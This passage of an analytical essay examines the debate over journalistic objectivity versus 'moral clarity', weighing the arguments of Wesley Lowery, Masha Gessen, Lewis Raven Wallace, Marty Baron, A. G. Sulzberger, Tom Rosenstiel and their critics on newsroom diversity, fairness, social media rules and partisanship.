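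Lowery set out a fuller programme in his 2023 CJR essay, beginning with a more varied staff. He writes that every event is a mosaic and each journalist can supply only some of the tiles, so a newsroom should reflect the country in race, gender identity, sexuality, religion, geography, culture and political inclination. Including political inclination would require a mostly liberal newsroom to hire conservatives.

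Lowery had told Nieman as early as 2015 that diversity was necessary for accuracy and not "some type of progressive ideal". A mosaic of different journalists' accounts only makes sense if they are describing the same world, and Lowery insists that they are. Others in the debate were less careful about this. A Los Angeles television executive told Downie and Heyward that her station now let people "tell their truth", as long as the station had its facts correct.

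Lowery also wants editors to judge a journalist's impartiality only by the edited, published work. He told Slate that a reporter who walks past a Black Lives Matter march could now have to answer for it, because somebody might call him an activist. Rules like that reward people who dislike a reporter's stories and search for old posts to get him removed. Saeed Ahmed, a former NPR news director, told Downie and Heyward that an editor once took him off a story because he supposedly couldn't be objective about Palestinians. Ahmed is neither Palestinian nor Arab, but he has a Muslim-sounding name. Under Lowery's rule, the editor would have had to find something wrong with an article.

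But the rule has a weakness that follows from the pyramid. If much of a journalist's bias lies in the choice of stories, it won't show up in the ones that ran. A housing reporter who despises landlords could file accurate reports on evictions for ten years, each of which would pass inspection, and never propose one about a tenant who wrecked an apartment. An editor would have to review years of work to see the pattern, as the Temple auditors did with a whole newspaper, and that takes much longer than reading the reporter's tweets.

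News organisations should also say what they value. Lowery suggests truth, democracy, the "equal and fair treatment of all people" and standing up for the vulnerable. Some newsrooms have done this. LAist, a public-radio news site in Los Angeles, publishes a list of values that includes "Democracy and civil participation are good things" and "Systematic racism exists". Its chief content officer told Downie and Heyward that these values seemed widely accepted to her, but acknowledged that the region was fairly liberal.

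Readers who know a newsroom's values can take them into account when they read its stories. But values as broad as Lowery's won't settle many arguments over a story. Supporters and opponents of affirmative action, for example, both appeal to equal treatment. LAist's statement about racism has a different problem, because it is a claim about how society works rather than a value. An LAist reporter investigating why a hospital's Black patients did worse than its white patients would need to be free to conclude that racism wasn't the cause.

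The essay ends with six working methods. *Rigor* means holding a story until the reporter has answered its central questions and tracked down the people involved. *Fairness* means hearing each of them out in good faith during the reporting, without guaranteeing that the paper will print everything they assert. *Context* means arranging the facts so that readers can connect them to other events and to history.

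*Transparency* requires journalists to disclose possible conflicts of interest and to stop pretending that they have no stake in what they cover, since they too pay taxes and worry about crime. *Nuance* means telling readers what is unknown and leaving in the details that complicate the story. *Clarity* requires direct language when the weight of the evidence is plain.

A traditional editor would object to little of this. Lowery cites the *Boston Globe*'s investigation of sexual abuse in the Catholic Church as one model of uncompromising reporting, and the *Globe*'s editor at the time was Marty Baron, who later threatened to fire Lowery from the *Post*. The hard cases arise where nuance and clarity conflict. When two editors argue over a headline, often one thinks the evidence is clear and the other doesn't, and the six methods provide no way to settle the dispute. Lowery seems to trust a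 varied staff to argue it out, which makes hiring very important.

He adds that newsrooms need funding that would protect all this from commercial pressure, but says much less about where to find it. If Ben Smith was right that publishers now depend on passionate subscribers, a newspaper that stopped flattering its advertisers could start flattering its readers instead.

### Gessen and Wallace

People often group Lowery with Masha Gessen and Lewis Raven Wallace, who ask for more than he does. All three spoke on a panel called "The Objectivity Wars" at Columbia University in September 2022. Cooperman (2022) writes in *Without Fear or Favor* that all the panelists, including Greenberg, agreed on rigorous fact-checking, fairness and an honest effort to correct for one's own biases.

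Gessen, a Russian-American writer for *The New Yorker*, told an audience that moral clarity would be "a much better ideal than objectivity". Kennedy's *At Columbia, clashing views over the value and even the meaning* recounts an example from March 2022, when the magazine published Gessen's long report on Russian atrocities in the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv. The editors had wanted a comment from the Russian government, which would have denied everything. Gessen refused, arguing that even a few lines of denial would have "contaminated" the story, and the editors gave way. Gessen doubted they would have done so on any other subject.

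Lowery's fairness rule might also allow a reporter to omit the denial, provided that someone had asked the Russians and considered their answer. Gessen objected to printing the denial at all, because doing so would give the Russian government "a platform to lie". This is about the strongest case for Gessen's argument, because Gessen and a photographer had documented the destruction themselves.

Even so, readers learn something from a government's denial, and a reporter can print it and refute it in the next clause. Reporters failed to do this with McCarthy's charges. Gessen's practice would also be dangerous as a general rule, because journalists are most tempted to leave out the other side's answer when they feel most certain, as the *Times*'s editors did about the Bolsheviks.

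Gessen thinks of objectivity as a style of neutral presentation, a "smooth, shiny language" that made Donald Trump's conduct look normal. Gessen also questions the idea of the independent observer. In Ukraine, the *New York Times* had resources for documenting the war that the Ukrainian state lacked, and an organisation that powerful helps to shape the events it claims only to watch. That is a good reason for the *Times* to be open about its influence, but not a reason to trust its reporting less, because a newspaper with more money can check more.

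Lowery differs from Gessen over what journalism is for. He wants journalism to give an accurate picture of the world and treats clear language as part of that. If moral clarity is the ideal, it is harder to say why a reporter should include a true fact that makes the victims look worse. Gessen would probably reject that worry. When the columnist Andrew Sullivan argued in 2020 that Lowery had given up moral complexity for moral clarity, Gessen replied in *The New Yorker* and, according to *The American Conservative*, accused Sullivan of setting up a false antithesis.

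Wallace bases his argument on his own experience. In the blog post for which *Marketplace* fired him, he said that he couldn't be impartial about attacks on trans people like himself. He told the Columbia audience that in the LGBTQ press, where he had worked, people used "the façade of objectivity" to silence and exclude journalists like him. He thinks reporters should acknowledge a moral position and write from it.

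The demand for neutrality falls unequally on reporters. One whose own rights nobody questions can easily sound detached about a bill on trans healthcare. But a reporter who declares a position tells readers only where he started, not whether he would publish a finding that hurt his side. A friend of Rosenstiel's used a notebook to check himself for this.

Wallace also uses the word "fact" more broadly than Lowery does. He thinks it is "a checkable fact" that Trump benefits from white supremacy. A reporter could check whether Trump's family business turned away Black tenants, but whether this amounts to benefiting from white supremacy depends on a definition that reporting can't supply.

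Lowery says he has never been a "movement journalist", although he thinks advocacy journalism has its place. He told Downie and Heyward that he was "whole-heartedly endorsing objectivity as properly defined". He and Wallace do agree on protecting reporters who speak publicly about their own lives.

### What *Beyond Objectivity* added

Leonard Downie had run the *Washington Post*'s newsroom from 1991 to 2008, and Andrew Heyward had been president of CBS News for nearly ten years. Their conclusion that objectivity was "outmoded" was a sign of how far the argument had spread. With four students at Arizona State University, they interviewed more than 75 news leaders, journalists and other experts, surveyed journalists, and read the scholarship.

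Many of the editors they spoke to had stopped using the word "objectivity". Kathleen Carroll, who used to run the Associated Press, gave it up in the early 1970s because she thought it meant the standards of "white, educated, fairly wealthy guys". Sally Buzbee of the *Post* said it had become a "political football". Joseph Kahn, Baquet's successor at the *Times*, still wanted the reporting process to be objective, but he rejected "both sides" stories that misrepresent reality.

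Downie and Heyward chose whom to interview, including many executives, so their interviews are better evidence of what the people in charge were thinking in 2022 than of how many journalists agreed. Emilio Garcia-Ruiz, the *Chronicle*'s editor, said there was a "consensus among younger journalists" that objectivity had to go. Buzbee thought it unfair to attribute the desire for advocacy to all young people. Downie and Heyward quote both but give no figures that would show who was right.

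They make six recommendations. Newsrooms should aim for truth as well as accuracy, and avoid mindless balance. They should hire and promote staff who reflect the community, and let them speak up. They should also have a clear policy on social media and political activity, put resources into original and investigative reporting, show readers how they work, and settle on a set of core values.

Most of this matches Lowery's programme, but the authors disagree with him about social media. They believe that a journalist represents the employer everywhere, and that expressing opinions on controversial issues damages the "perception of fairness". Lowery objects to this concern with appearances. They are also "leery" of journalists who claim moral clarity on such issues.

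They are more relaxed about the convictions of a whole newsroom than about those of a single reporter. They suggest that an organisation might treat opposition to systemic racism the way it treats the reality of climate change, as a premise that affects how many stories it runs and what point of view they take. This seems backwards, because an editor can push back against one reporter's moral certainty, but once a newsroom has adopted a premise, the people who would normally push back have already agreed to it. They warn against a "new rigid orthodoxy", but none of their six recommendations makes anyone responsible for preventing one.

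### Whether a different staff reports different news

Lowery and *Beyond Objectivity* both assume that a more varied staff will produce more accurate news. This is the least well supported part of the case, partly because nobody has good figures on who works in newsrooms. Kennedy reports that Meredith Clark, a professor who ran the main industry survey of newsroom diversity, resigned because so few newsrooms would answer it. Lowery thinks they "don't want to be embarrassed". The available figures come from organisations willing to share them, so they probably overstate the industry's diversity.

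Journalists of colour made up 37 percent of the newsroom at *USA Today* and 34 percent at the *San Francisco Chronicle*, according to figures Downie and Heyward collected. The share at the *Tampa Bay Times* was 24 percent in February 2022, in a region where people of colour were 34 percent of the population. Such totals can hide gaps in representation. The *Inquirer* put its share at over 30 percent, but critics pointed out that it had no Black male reporters outside the sports department.

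The Temple audit is the best evidence about coverage. It found that the *Inquirer*'s stories "overrepresented white and male voices", as Lowery would predict, but it doesn't show that the makeup of the staff caused this. The auditors pointed to sourcing norms and editing traditions, which new recruits of any race would learn in their first few months.

Julia Wallace, a former editor of the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution*, gave Downie and Heyward a reason to doubt that hiring is enough. When they asked her whether the recent rise in the number of women running newsrooms had changed much, she said, "Not really." She said women who reached the top had done so by "men's rules". Lowery could accept this, since he has always said that newsrooms push out people who challenge their conventions. But it makes his claim hard to test, because if coverage doesn't improve after a newsroom diversifies, he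 can blame the old rules.

Other editors were more encouraging. Mark Katches, of the *Tampa Bay Times*, said his paper had covered the LGBTQ community better since setting up a diversity committee. The *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page essay by a Latina reporter about the low vaccination rate in her own community, a subject an outsider might have missed or handled clumsily. But these editors were assessing their own papers, and one good essay doesn't show how the rest of the coverage changed.

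Lowery's evidence includes an exercise from a course he taught at Colorado College. He asked the students whether the press had ever covered a community they belonged to, such as a school, a sports team or a place of worship. All of them said yes, and nearly all thought the coverage had been bad because reporters had got basic details wrong or missed the context.

The exercise supports his view that outsiders misreport the communities they visit, but it also suggests that race is only part of the problem, because outsiders get sports teams wrong too. A newsroom could fix some of this by keeping a reporter on the same beat for several years. Waldman wants local reporters "from those communities, ideally, but certainly in those communities", which leaves open how much of the benefit comes from reporters' backgrounds and how much from their presence in the community. To find out, a researcher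 could compare coverage of the same beat before and after its staff changed, or give reporters from different backgrounds the same assignment and compare whom they called. Neither Lowery nor Downie and Heyward cite such a comparison.

The historical evidence is stronger. White newspapers justified lynchings and played down their number, while Ida B. Wells, a Black journalist, investigated them and defended the victims when respectable opinion considered her work dangerous. An all-white press missed or hid one of the worst things happening in the country. But it is much harder to infer from this history what readers in Tampa would gain if the share of journalists of colour at their paper rose from 24 to 34 percent.

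## The case for objectivity as a method

Objectivity's best-known defenders accept much of Lowery's complaint. They agree that white, male editors mistook their own assumptions for neutral ones, and that reporters too often gave unequal claims equal weight. They disagree with objectivity's more radical critics about the remedy. They think newsrooms made these mistakes because they practised objectivity badly, and should therefore practise it better.

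### Bias as a failure of method

In his lecture that summer, Rosenstiel argued that "default culture" breaks the rules of objective inquiry. An editor can't correct for a viewpoint he has never noticed. Personal experience helps reporters see what to look for and where they might go wrong, but it is only "where our inquiry begins". He wants journalists to bring their backgrounds into newsroom arguments. A religious reporter, for example, should be able to tell a secular newsroom why a story offended her.

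Rosenstiel had said that when an election result baffles journalists and their audiences, journalism has failed. Kathleen McElroy, who ran the University of Texas journalism school and chaired the session, replied that after 2016 reporters rushed to interview more white people about what had happened, while many people of colour had expected the result. Those reporters had noticed a gap in their understanding and tried to fill it, much as Rosenstiel recommends, but they still asked the wrong people. His method depends on somebody knowing whom to ask, which is a good argument for the mixed staff Lowery wants.

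Greenberg concedes that white men shaped the ideal of objectivity and that their prejudices affected how they pursued it. But he argues that flawed practice may not discredit a sound ideal, and that Lippmann's skin colour no more refutes objectivity than Newton's refutes gravity. The comparison is weak because objectivity is a practice, which people can reasonably judge by its results in ordinary newsrooms. His better evidence is that *Newsweek*'s white editors in the 1960s included Black perspectives far more readily than the editors of Southern dailies did, which suggests that white journalists could do better without giving up the ideal.

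Greenberg's best point concerns police shootings. Lowery had suggested that editors consider holding any significant account of a shooting until their staff had found the "side" of the person the police shot. Greenberg finds this reasonable, and notes that it calls for more "both sides" reporting, not less. Lowery seems to agree. In Mosaic Theory, he describes stories based only on police statements as lacking objectivity in both the process and the published product.

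A. G. Sulzberger, the *Times* publisher, made a similar case in May 2023. He prefers the word "independence", which he defines as a commitment to following facts wherever they lead. Sulzberger (2023) admits in *Journalism's Essential Value* that news organisations wrongly suggested minority journalists couldn't cover their own communities fairly, and rarely asked whether white men could cover white men. He calls this "a failure of independence rather than an indictment of it", and approvingly quotes Lowery's passage about the mosaic. Keith Woods, who works on diversity at NPR, was unimpressed by the new word and told McBride, "It's the same argument."

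### Certainty and doubt

Rosenstiel liked Lowery's op-ed but worried about the phrase "moral clarity", because Nazis and the Boogaloo Boys, a far-right movement, have plenty of clarity in their own minds. He also thinks that reporting usually reduces clarity, because the more points of view a reporter understands, the more complicated the subject becomes. "Knowledge creates doubt," he said. He offered "moral curiosity" as one of several possible replacements.

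The extremists show that feeling certain is no evidence of being right. Lowery doesn't claim otherwise in his op-ed, since he asks for clear words once the reporting has established the facts. Reporting often removes doubt. A reporter covering a police shooting may start with a vague official statement and end with a video and three witnesses. She may then know exactly who fired but still be unsure what the city should do about its police.

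Sulzberger cites the work of Hannah Beech, a *Times* reporter who interviewed four young sisters in a camp for the Rohingya, a Muslim minority whom Myanmar's army had persecuted. The girls told her that soldiers had burned their home, killed their mother and abducted their father. Beech's doubts grew, and after days of further reporting she found that little of this was true. Aid groups couldn't help everyone, and four orphans were more likely to get their attention than an intact family. She published what she had found, and pointed out that such false stories helped Myanmar's government claim that the atrocities were a trick.

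A reporter who judged stories by whether they helped the victims would have had a reason to drop Beech's article. This is a problem for Gessen, who worried that including the other side's denial would contaminate an account of atrocities. But Beech would have written the same article under Lowery's rules of rigor and nuance.

Sulzberger's other example is about whether editors should weigh the consequences of publishing a story. In September 2018 the *Times* reported that Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general overseeing the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election, had suggested secretly recording Trump and discussed removing him from office. Many of Trump's opponents were furious that the story gave the president a pretext to fire Rosenstein. Sulzberger thinks editors should generally ask only whether a story is true and important. He allows narrow exceptions, such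 as protecting dissidents from reprisals, but distrusts them. The *Times* once held a story about warrantless wiretapping for most of a year because the Bush administration said publication would lead to deaths, and many now think that decision was wrong.

Greenberg doubts that reporters are equipped to make moral judgments about policy. He writes that finding the right moral position is "certainly beyond the capacity of a daily journalist working at digital speed". His example is Georgia's new voting law. He thinks Republicans are trying to constrain democracy by limiting the vote, but that view doesn't settle how a statehouse reporter should cover the law. The *Times* analyst Nate Cohn reviewed the academic research and found that the law was unlikely to have much effect on turnout. Greenberg asks whether a paper committed to being "pro-democracy" would have to ignore that finding.

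Lowery replies in Mosaic Theory that he never made the argument Greenberg is attacking. This is fair, because the examples he repeats from his op-ed are about police shootings and politicians who use racist stereotypes, not whether a law is good. Greenberg's objection works better against Wallace, who wants reporters to take a moral stance. Even so, reporters can't leave every moral judgment to columnists. An editor who assigns four people to prison deaths and one to golf has decided what matters, and Sulzberger himself says that journalists naturally tend toward stories about injustice.

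### Judges, doctors and reporters

Marty Baron, who had retired from the *Post*, defended objectivity in a speech at Brandeis University in March 2023. He described himself as "part of a diminishing minority", according to *Martin Baron defends objectivity as the ultimate standard for journalism*. The *Post* published a version of the speech as *We want objective judges and doctors. Why not journalists too?* Baron does not mention his disputes with Lowery in the essay, though Yglesias (2023), in *"Objective" journalism was a business model*, thought they had shaped it.

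Baron argues that journalists should expect objectivity of themselves because they expect it of judges, juries, police officers, doctors, scientists and lenders, and expose those who fall short. In a passage from his 2023 book, reprinted as *The Case for Objective, Investigative, and Local Journalism* (2024), he defines objectivity as keeping an open mind, using a rigorous method, and reporting "directly and fearlessly what we find to be fact". He denies that it means neutrality or giving every assertion equal weight.

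According to Columbia Magazine, Wallace recalled meetings at his old job in public radio about whether two stories on Trump's lies required a third about something good he had done. On Baron's account they don't, just as a judge who has convicted two defendants doesn't have to acquit the third.

Baron's comparison of journalists to judges and doctors helps Lowery's argument more than Baron may have intended. A judge rules after hearing both sides, and a good doctor who finds cancer tells the patient, even if the news is unwelcome. Softening the conclusion would not make either more objective, and Lowery complains that newspapers soften theirs.

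The comparison with judges supports Baron's position on tweeting. We expect judges to stay out of politics and to withdraw from a case if people could reasonably doubt their impartiality, even if they would have ruled fairly. A surgeon, however, can march for gun control without alarming many patients, who care mainly about how well she operates. Reporters fall somewhere between the two, since readers can check some of their work but must take a lot of it on trust. Judges also have statutes that define fraud and appeal courts that can correct their rulings, while a reporter deciding whether a policy is cruel has nothing comparable.

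Lowery answered Baron the following month in his CJR essay. He accused retired editors of giving "duplicitous speeches decrying a misunderstanding they themselves created". He wrote that these editors now call Trump a racist and a liar after restricting their own reporters' use of those words. He also objected that Baron had blamed a few young journalists and the academics who encouraged them for an argument nearly a century old.

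Baron could be guilty of all this and still be right about what objectivity is. But if editors who believed in telling readers plainly what their reporters had found were as timid as Lowery says, a good definition does little to change a newsroom. Baron would presumably say that the editors should have applied the definition more firmly. He wrote, in a passage that Sulzberger quotes, that "failure to achieve standards does not obviate the need for them."

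### What Lowery wrote in 2020

Lowery insists that he never asked anyone to give up objectivity. In the CJR essay, he listed three positions that critics had wrongly attributed to him: that journalists should replace the focus on objective facts, that they should stop seeing all sides of a story, and that objectivity is "inherently" racist.

He returned to the subject in June 2026 because the journalist Tara Henley was about to publish a book defending objectivity and had described his views in a preview. In Mosaic Theory he complains that neither she nor Greenberg contacted him before writing about his beliefs. He says he emailed Greenberg about the errors at the time and that Greenberg refused to correct them.

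Greenberg didn't need to interview Lowery to criticize his op-ed, but he also speculated about Lowery's motives, and a phone call would have helped with that. The omission is awkward because Greenberg told Henley's podcast that journalists keep their biases in check partly by talking to multiple sources. The two camps have had some direct contact, though. Wink (2021), in *What is newsroom objectivity?*, describes a discussion he moderated between Lowery, Rosenstiel and Alexis Johnson, the reporter whom the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* took off protest coverage. Greenberg and Lowery were both on the Columbia panel in 2022, after Greenberg's essay appeared.

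Critics who rely on Lowery's tweets have a reasonable case. He called "both-sides journalism" a "failed experiment", declared that "the old way must go", and wanted to rebuild the industry from "a place of moral clarity". Lowery complains of critics who rely on a single sentence, but Greenberg quotes four, and together they sound like a proposal to replace one approach with another. It is less clear what Lowery wanted to replace, because he put "objectivity" in quotation marks.

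The op-ed is more careful. Lowery said he had long wanted journalists "to abandon the appearance of objectivity as the aspirational journalistic standard" and to focus instead on being fair and telling the truth. In Mosaic Theory he quotes only the end of that sentence, as proof that he was "explicitly endorsing" objectivity. The part he leaves out helps his case, because it shows he was objecting to the appearance of objectivity. It also shows why people misread him, since anyone who skipped "the appearance of" would have thought he was rejecting objectivity itself.

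"Explicitly" is too strong, because in the quoted passages Lowery recommends accuracy and hard questions for both sides without calling them objective. He also criticised "neutral objectivity" and set "moral clarity" against it, so Reason's *Journalists Abandoning 'Objectivity' for 'Moral Clarity'* had some basis for reporting that he wanted moral clarity to replace neutral objectivity. That summary is fair as long as readers notice the word "neutral". Others also criticised neutrality. Ingram's *What comes after we get rid of objectivity in journalism?* quotes a participant in CJR's 2020 discussions who thought people were angry about "BS neutrality" and were "incorrectly calling" it objectivity.

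Lowery is right to reject the charge that he thinks objectivity is inherently racist. Greenberg's evidence is Lowery's statement that newsrooms accept the views of whiteness "as the objective neutral", which describes how newsrooms behave. Lowery was harsher at Columbia, where he said that objectivity, properly defined, is "completely anodyne", but that in practice it "has always been a censorious force, never an expansive force". Cases like the AP's firing of Morris Watson show that employers have invoked objectivity to get rid of people. They don't show that it never did any good, and the *Boston Globe* investigation that Lowery admires came from Baron's newsroom.

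Lowery also complains that Greenberg ignored his main demand, that newsrooms hire and keep a more diverse staff. Greenberg's essay doesn't discuss it, though Lowery acknowledges that Greenberg later told Henley he agreed with it.

On the central question, the op-ed supports Lowery, and Greenberg came close to admitting it. He wrote that the op-ed's recommendations sounded "an awful lot like the old way", and concluded that perhaps all Lowery and Wallace wanted was "the right to tweet". That conclusion is unfair to Lowery, who had also written about hiring, sourcing and euphemism. Still, if both sides want reporters to check their facts, question their own assumptions and report the result plainly, they must disagree about something else.

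### Whether a story must also seem fair

Lowery finds part of the case for objectivity as a method in Greenberg's interview with Henley. According to Mosaic Theory, Greenberg described objectivity there as a methodical process that leads to a product the audience will perceive as truthful. Lowery accepts the process but rejects audience perception as the test, because he thinks editors have a white reader in mind. He had already written in 2023 that journalists should not aim "to be perceived as impartial by the people we imagine are our readers". Ethics Alarms, a hostile blog, made this passage the subject of its *Unethical Quote Of The Day* (2023).

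The AP's 2020 election count is an example of why it matters whether people see a news organisation as impartial. Four days after the election, the AP finished reviewing the Pennsylvania vote and declared that Joe Biden had won the state. Greenberg thinks the country got through the following weeks partly because so many news organisations trusted the AP's count. Trump's supporters would have found it much easier to dismiss an equally accurate count by an openly Democratic organisation.

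Sulzberger admits that newsrooms' desire to be seen as independent helped produce false balance on climate change, but he defends language rules meant to keep partisan terms out of the news. The *Times* generally describes people as for or against abortion rights, avoiding "pro-life" and "pro-choice". It generally calls a Palestinian who carries out an attack in Israel a "militant", which annoys readers who would prefer "terrorist" and those who would prefer "freedom fighter".

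Woods told McBride about a discussion at NPR in which somebody kept citing what "the audience" needed, until a newer colleague asked which audience. The next question was whether they meant the audience NPR had or the one it wanted. A newsroom that hopes to attract younger listeners can't simply defer to its existing ones, and Woods said younger people of all races want more candour.

Editors can distinguish courtesy from concealment by asking whether a change of wording withholds information. Replacing "pro-life" with "opposes abortion rights" withholds nothing, but "officer-involved shooting" leaves out who fired. Both camps could accept this test, although it doesn't settle every case. When an editor cuts the word "racist", readers may disagree about whether the cut removed a fact or an opinion.

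### Opinions outside the newspaper

In May 2021 the AP fired Emily Wilder, 22, a few weeks after hiring her. She had tweeted about fighting between Israel and Hamas, a conflict she wasn't covering, and had mocked the idea of objectivity. Greenberg thinks her bosses could have reprimanded her instead, but he defends their rule because strangers read reporters' tweets, which affect how they receive the reporting. He doesn't object to tweets like those Lowery sent during the search for the Boston Marathon bombers, which reported where the police were and became part of the *Globe*'s Pulitzer-winning entry.

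Sulzberger prohibits his journalists from supporting politicians or political causes. Lowery asks for much more freedom than that rule allows. In a passage of his op-ed quoted in Pixel Envy's *A Reckoning Over Objectivity, Led by Black Journalists*, he says that promising never to reveal a personal bias on any platform would be "a life sentence of public thoughtlessness".

Objectivity as a method doesn't clearly favour either allowing reporters to state their opinions publicly or forbidding it. Keeping quiet about an opinion doesn't make a reporter less biased. Rosenstiel suggests that a reporter interviewing a white supremacist might begin by saying who he is and that he disagrees with everything the man believes, then ask for help in understanding him. If the reporter can tell the man this, it is hard to see why he shouldn't tell his readers.

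A better argument for restraint than appearances is that a reporter who has publicly taken a position may be embarrassed to publish evidence against it, whereas a private opinion is easier to drop. That would justify asking reporters to keep quiet about open questions on their own beat, but not firing Wilder, who wasn't covering Gaza.

Rosenstiel has his students write a social media policy for a news organisation, and he told McBride that they do it better than the *Post* or the *Times*. The students would generally let reporters march and state their social values, but not endorse candidates or put political signs on their lawns. An editor would still have to decide whether reporters could join a march for abortion rights a week before an election.

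### Who decides that the evidence is clear

Like Lowery, Sulzberger wants journalists to state established facts plainly, and he treats some moral questions as settled, such as whether racism is wrong and whether women deserve equal rights. He considers others open, including whether colleges should take race into account in admissions. He would "err on the side of treating areas of serious political contest as open".

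Sulzberger and Lowery fear different mistakes. Sulzberger cites beliefs that journalists accepted too readily: that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, that Trump had little chance of winning in 2016, and that inflation was no longer a serious risk. Lowery points to how the press covered lynchings and police shootings. Both sets of failures are real, so the history doesn't show which approach is the better default.

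Political disagreement alone does not show that a question is open. Polls have consistently found that most Republican voters believe Trump won in 2020, and Sulzberger rightly wants the *Times* to call that belief false. He must therefore be relying on a judgment about which disputes are reasonable. His editors make that judgment, and Lowery objects to how editors like them have made it in the past.

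The *Times*'s coverage of medical care for transgender children shows how hard this can be. The paper reported on disagreements among doctors, and critics said this reporting lent legitimacy to attacks on trans people's rights. One critic wrote that when one person says "I want to live" and another says no, they aren't having a debate. Sulzberger answered that the critics wanted the paper to treat some questions as settled when society was still working through them.

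They were partly arguing about different questions. Whether trans people deserve equal rights is a moral question, and Sulzberger's own principles would settle it. Whether a particular treatment helps a particular fourteen-year-old is largely a medical question, and a reporter can look for studies on it. But editors also have to decide how often and how prominently to cover the medical question, and studies can't settle that.

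McBride reported that gay and trans journalists were upset because nobody with a stake in the coverage had taken part in the decisions. Woods agreed that the *Times* needed to consider a vulnerable group's point of view, but he called the complaint that "there were no Black people in the room" a "low standard". He wondered how many trans journalists the paper would have needed, and thought the answer was to "report until you know", whether that took one person or seven.

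That is good advice for the reporter, but an editor eventually has to decide that the reporter knows enough. At the *Times*, the executive editor answers to Sulzberger, who conceded to Folkenflik (2023), in *'New York Times' publisher*, that his view of the job put him at odds with others in his newsroom.

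## The charge that moral clarity makes news partisan

Baron and Sulzberger mostly worried that reporters would make up their minds too early. Other critics went further and predicted that if a newsroom adopted moral clarity as its standard, its moral judgments would follow the views of one political party, it would stop airing opinions it had judged immoral, and its reporters, sure of who was right, would get facts wrong.

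Critics often made all these predictions together, but each can be true without the others. A newspaper could lean left on every moral question and still publish its opponents daily and make fewer mistakes than its rivals. A newspaper with no party allegiance could also refuse to publish anyone who disagreed with it.

### Whose morals

Matt Welch, an editor at the libertarian magazine *Reason*, made the most careful case that moral clarity would make news partisan. He was responding to a June 2020 column by Margaret Sullivan, then the media columnist of the *Washington Post*, who thought journalists should stand up for racial justice and gender equity and against economic inequality. Welch said he agreed, then asked whether this committed a reporter to believing that civil rights include the right to own a gun, that gender equity requires the government to set wages, or that opposing inequality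 means supporting a tax on the very rich.

Nearly everyone endorses the general values, but the parties disagree about what they require. A reporter who has promised to stand up for gender equity has to decide what that means in practice, and she will probably adopt the views of the people around her. If most of her colleagues vote for Democrats, her coverage will drift towards the Democratic position without anyone intending it. Fox News, which quoted Sullivan's column at length, reported that she didn't want mainstream reporters working on political campaigns. That limit wouldn't stop a reporter from taking her party's side on wages.

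Welch also complained of a double standard. Lowery's op-ed faulted Senator Cotton for "unsubstantiated assertions" but made several of its own, such as the claim that the newsroom revolts were a predictable result of the media's "labored refusal to racially integrate". On the day the *Times* staff revolted over Cotton's op-ed, the paper also ran one encouraging people to cut off relatives until they marched or gave money for Black lives. Neither piece got nearly as much scrutiny as Cotton's. Some of the difference is reasonable, since a claim that antifa was infiltrating marches is easier to check than a claim about an industry's culture, and a senator was proposing to use soldiers. Still, editors who expect op-eds to substantiate their assertions should hold Lowery's to the same standard.

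Jesse Singal, a journalist who writes a newsletter, accepts part of Lowery's case, including that reporters have trusted the police too much, but objects to how people apply it. His example in *"Moral Clarity" Sounds Like A Great Concept In Theory* is an article in Recode, the technology section of the website Vox. It quoted a writer who had left the publishing platform Substack because, the writer said, some authors there "actively hate trans people and women", and it listed Matthew Yglesias among them. Singal says there was no evidence at all for this charge and that Recode repeated it without saying so. He had heard no complaint about this from advocates of moral clarity. He suspects many of them take the phrase to mean that journalists should presume an accusation is true unless it comes from the police.

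Singal describes the same mistake reporters made with Joseph McCarthy's charges, and a reporter following Lowery's rules would have caught it. So his example is a good argument for applying moral clarity evenly, but a weaker one against moral clarity itself. Silence on Twitter about one article also doesn't prove much about what a whole camp believes.

James Bennet reported something closer to open partisanship. In his 2023 essay for *The Economist*, excerpted in Axios' *James Bennet says NYT guilty of "illiberal bias" in new Economist takedown*, he recalled a newsroom editor telling him that because Bennet was publishing more conservatives, the editor felt he had to push his own department further left. Another senior editor urged him to put trigger warnings on pieces by conservatives. If Bennet remembers correctly, the first editor was describing a political aim, which Greenberg, Baron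 and Lowery would all condemn. But Bennet named neither editor and had reason to resent the paper. The conversations also took place before he lost his job, so that summer's argument over moral clarity can't have caused them.

Jay Rosen replied that the parties were not alike. Balance makes sense, he argued on PressThink, in a "debate club democracy", where people share the same facts and disagree about what to do. He thought the Trump administration no longer shared those facts and was attacking the authorities that such a debate relies on to settle disputes, including government scientists, inspectors general and the intelligence agencies. In his view, the *Times* had reported these attacks one by one but, because it wanted its critics to trust it, would not draw the conclusion and make it one of the paper's core values. Nikole Hannah-Jones, a *Times* reporter, had said much the same on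 CNN the day Bennet resigned.

Rosen is right that lopsided coverage doesn't prove partisanship, since one party's leaders may say more false things. But a reporter can correct false statements by checking the facts, without declaring core values. Once a newspaper has adopted a conclusion about a whole party, its staff will be slow to notice when that party is right. One conclusion Rosen proposed is that American police work is "systemized suspicion of Black people" rather than law enforcement within the Constitution. A reporter at a paper committed to that view would also struggle to write about a police department that had improved.

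### What a newspaper owes to views it rejects

Roger Cohen, a *Times* columnist who had never believed in objectivity, feared moral clarity for a different reason. In Gulf News' *George Floyd, Tom Cotton and the outcry over ‘both sides’ journalism*, he called Cotton's op-ed "odious" and its editing flawed. He also wrote that racism in the United States was systemic and that white-dominated newsrooms were ill-equipped to cover it. But he thought "a place of moral clarity" could easily come to mean one with a single truth, where anyone who deviates from it is finished. Millions of Americans agreed with Cotton, and Cohen believed that even a flawless edit would have provoked fury at the paper.

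Cohen drew on his time in Bosnia in the 1990s, when he crossed the front line to interview Ratko Mladić and Radovan Karadžić, the Serb leaders whom an international court later convicted of genocide there. He didn't think he was being objective. "My goal was to describe evil," he wrote. This is a good defence of interviewing terrible people, but it doesn't quite justify publishing their op-eds, because Cohen reported what the two men believed in an article of his own.

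Sullivan's argument depends on that difference. She wanted Cotton's views "known, but not amplified", and suggested that a reporter examine them in a news story that gave context and checked his facts. Such a story would probably have included the facts about 1992 that Cotton left out. She also pointed out that every editor refuses some opinions. The *Times* would never have let the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones write an op-ed about the Sandy Hook school massacre.

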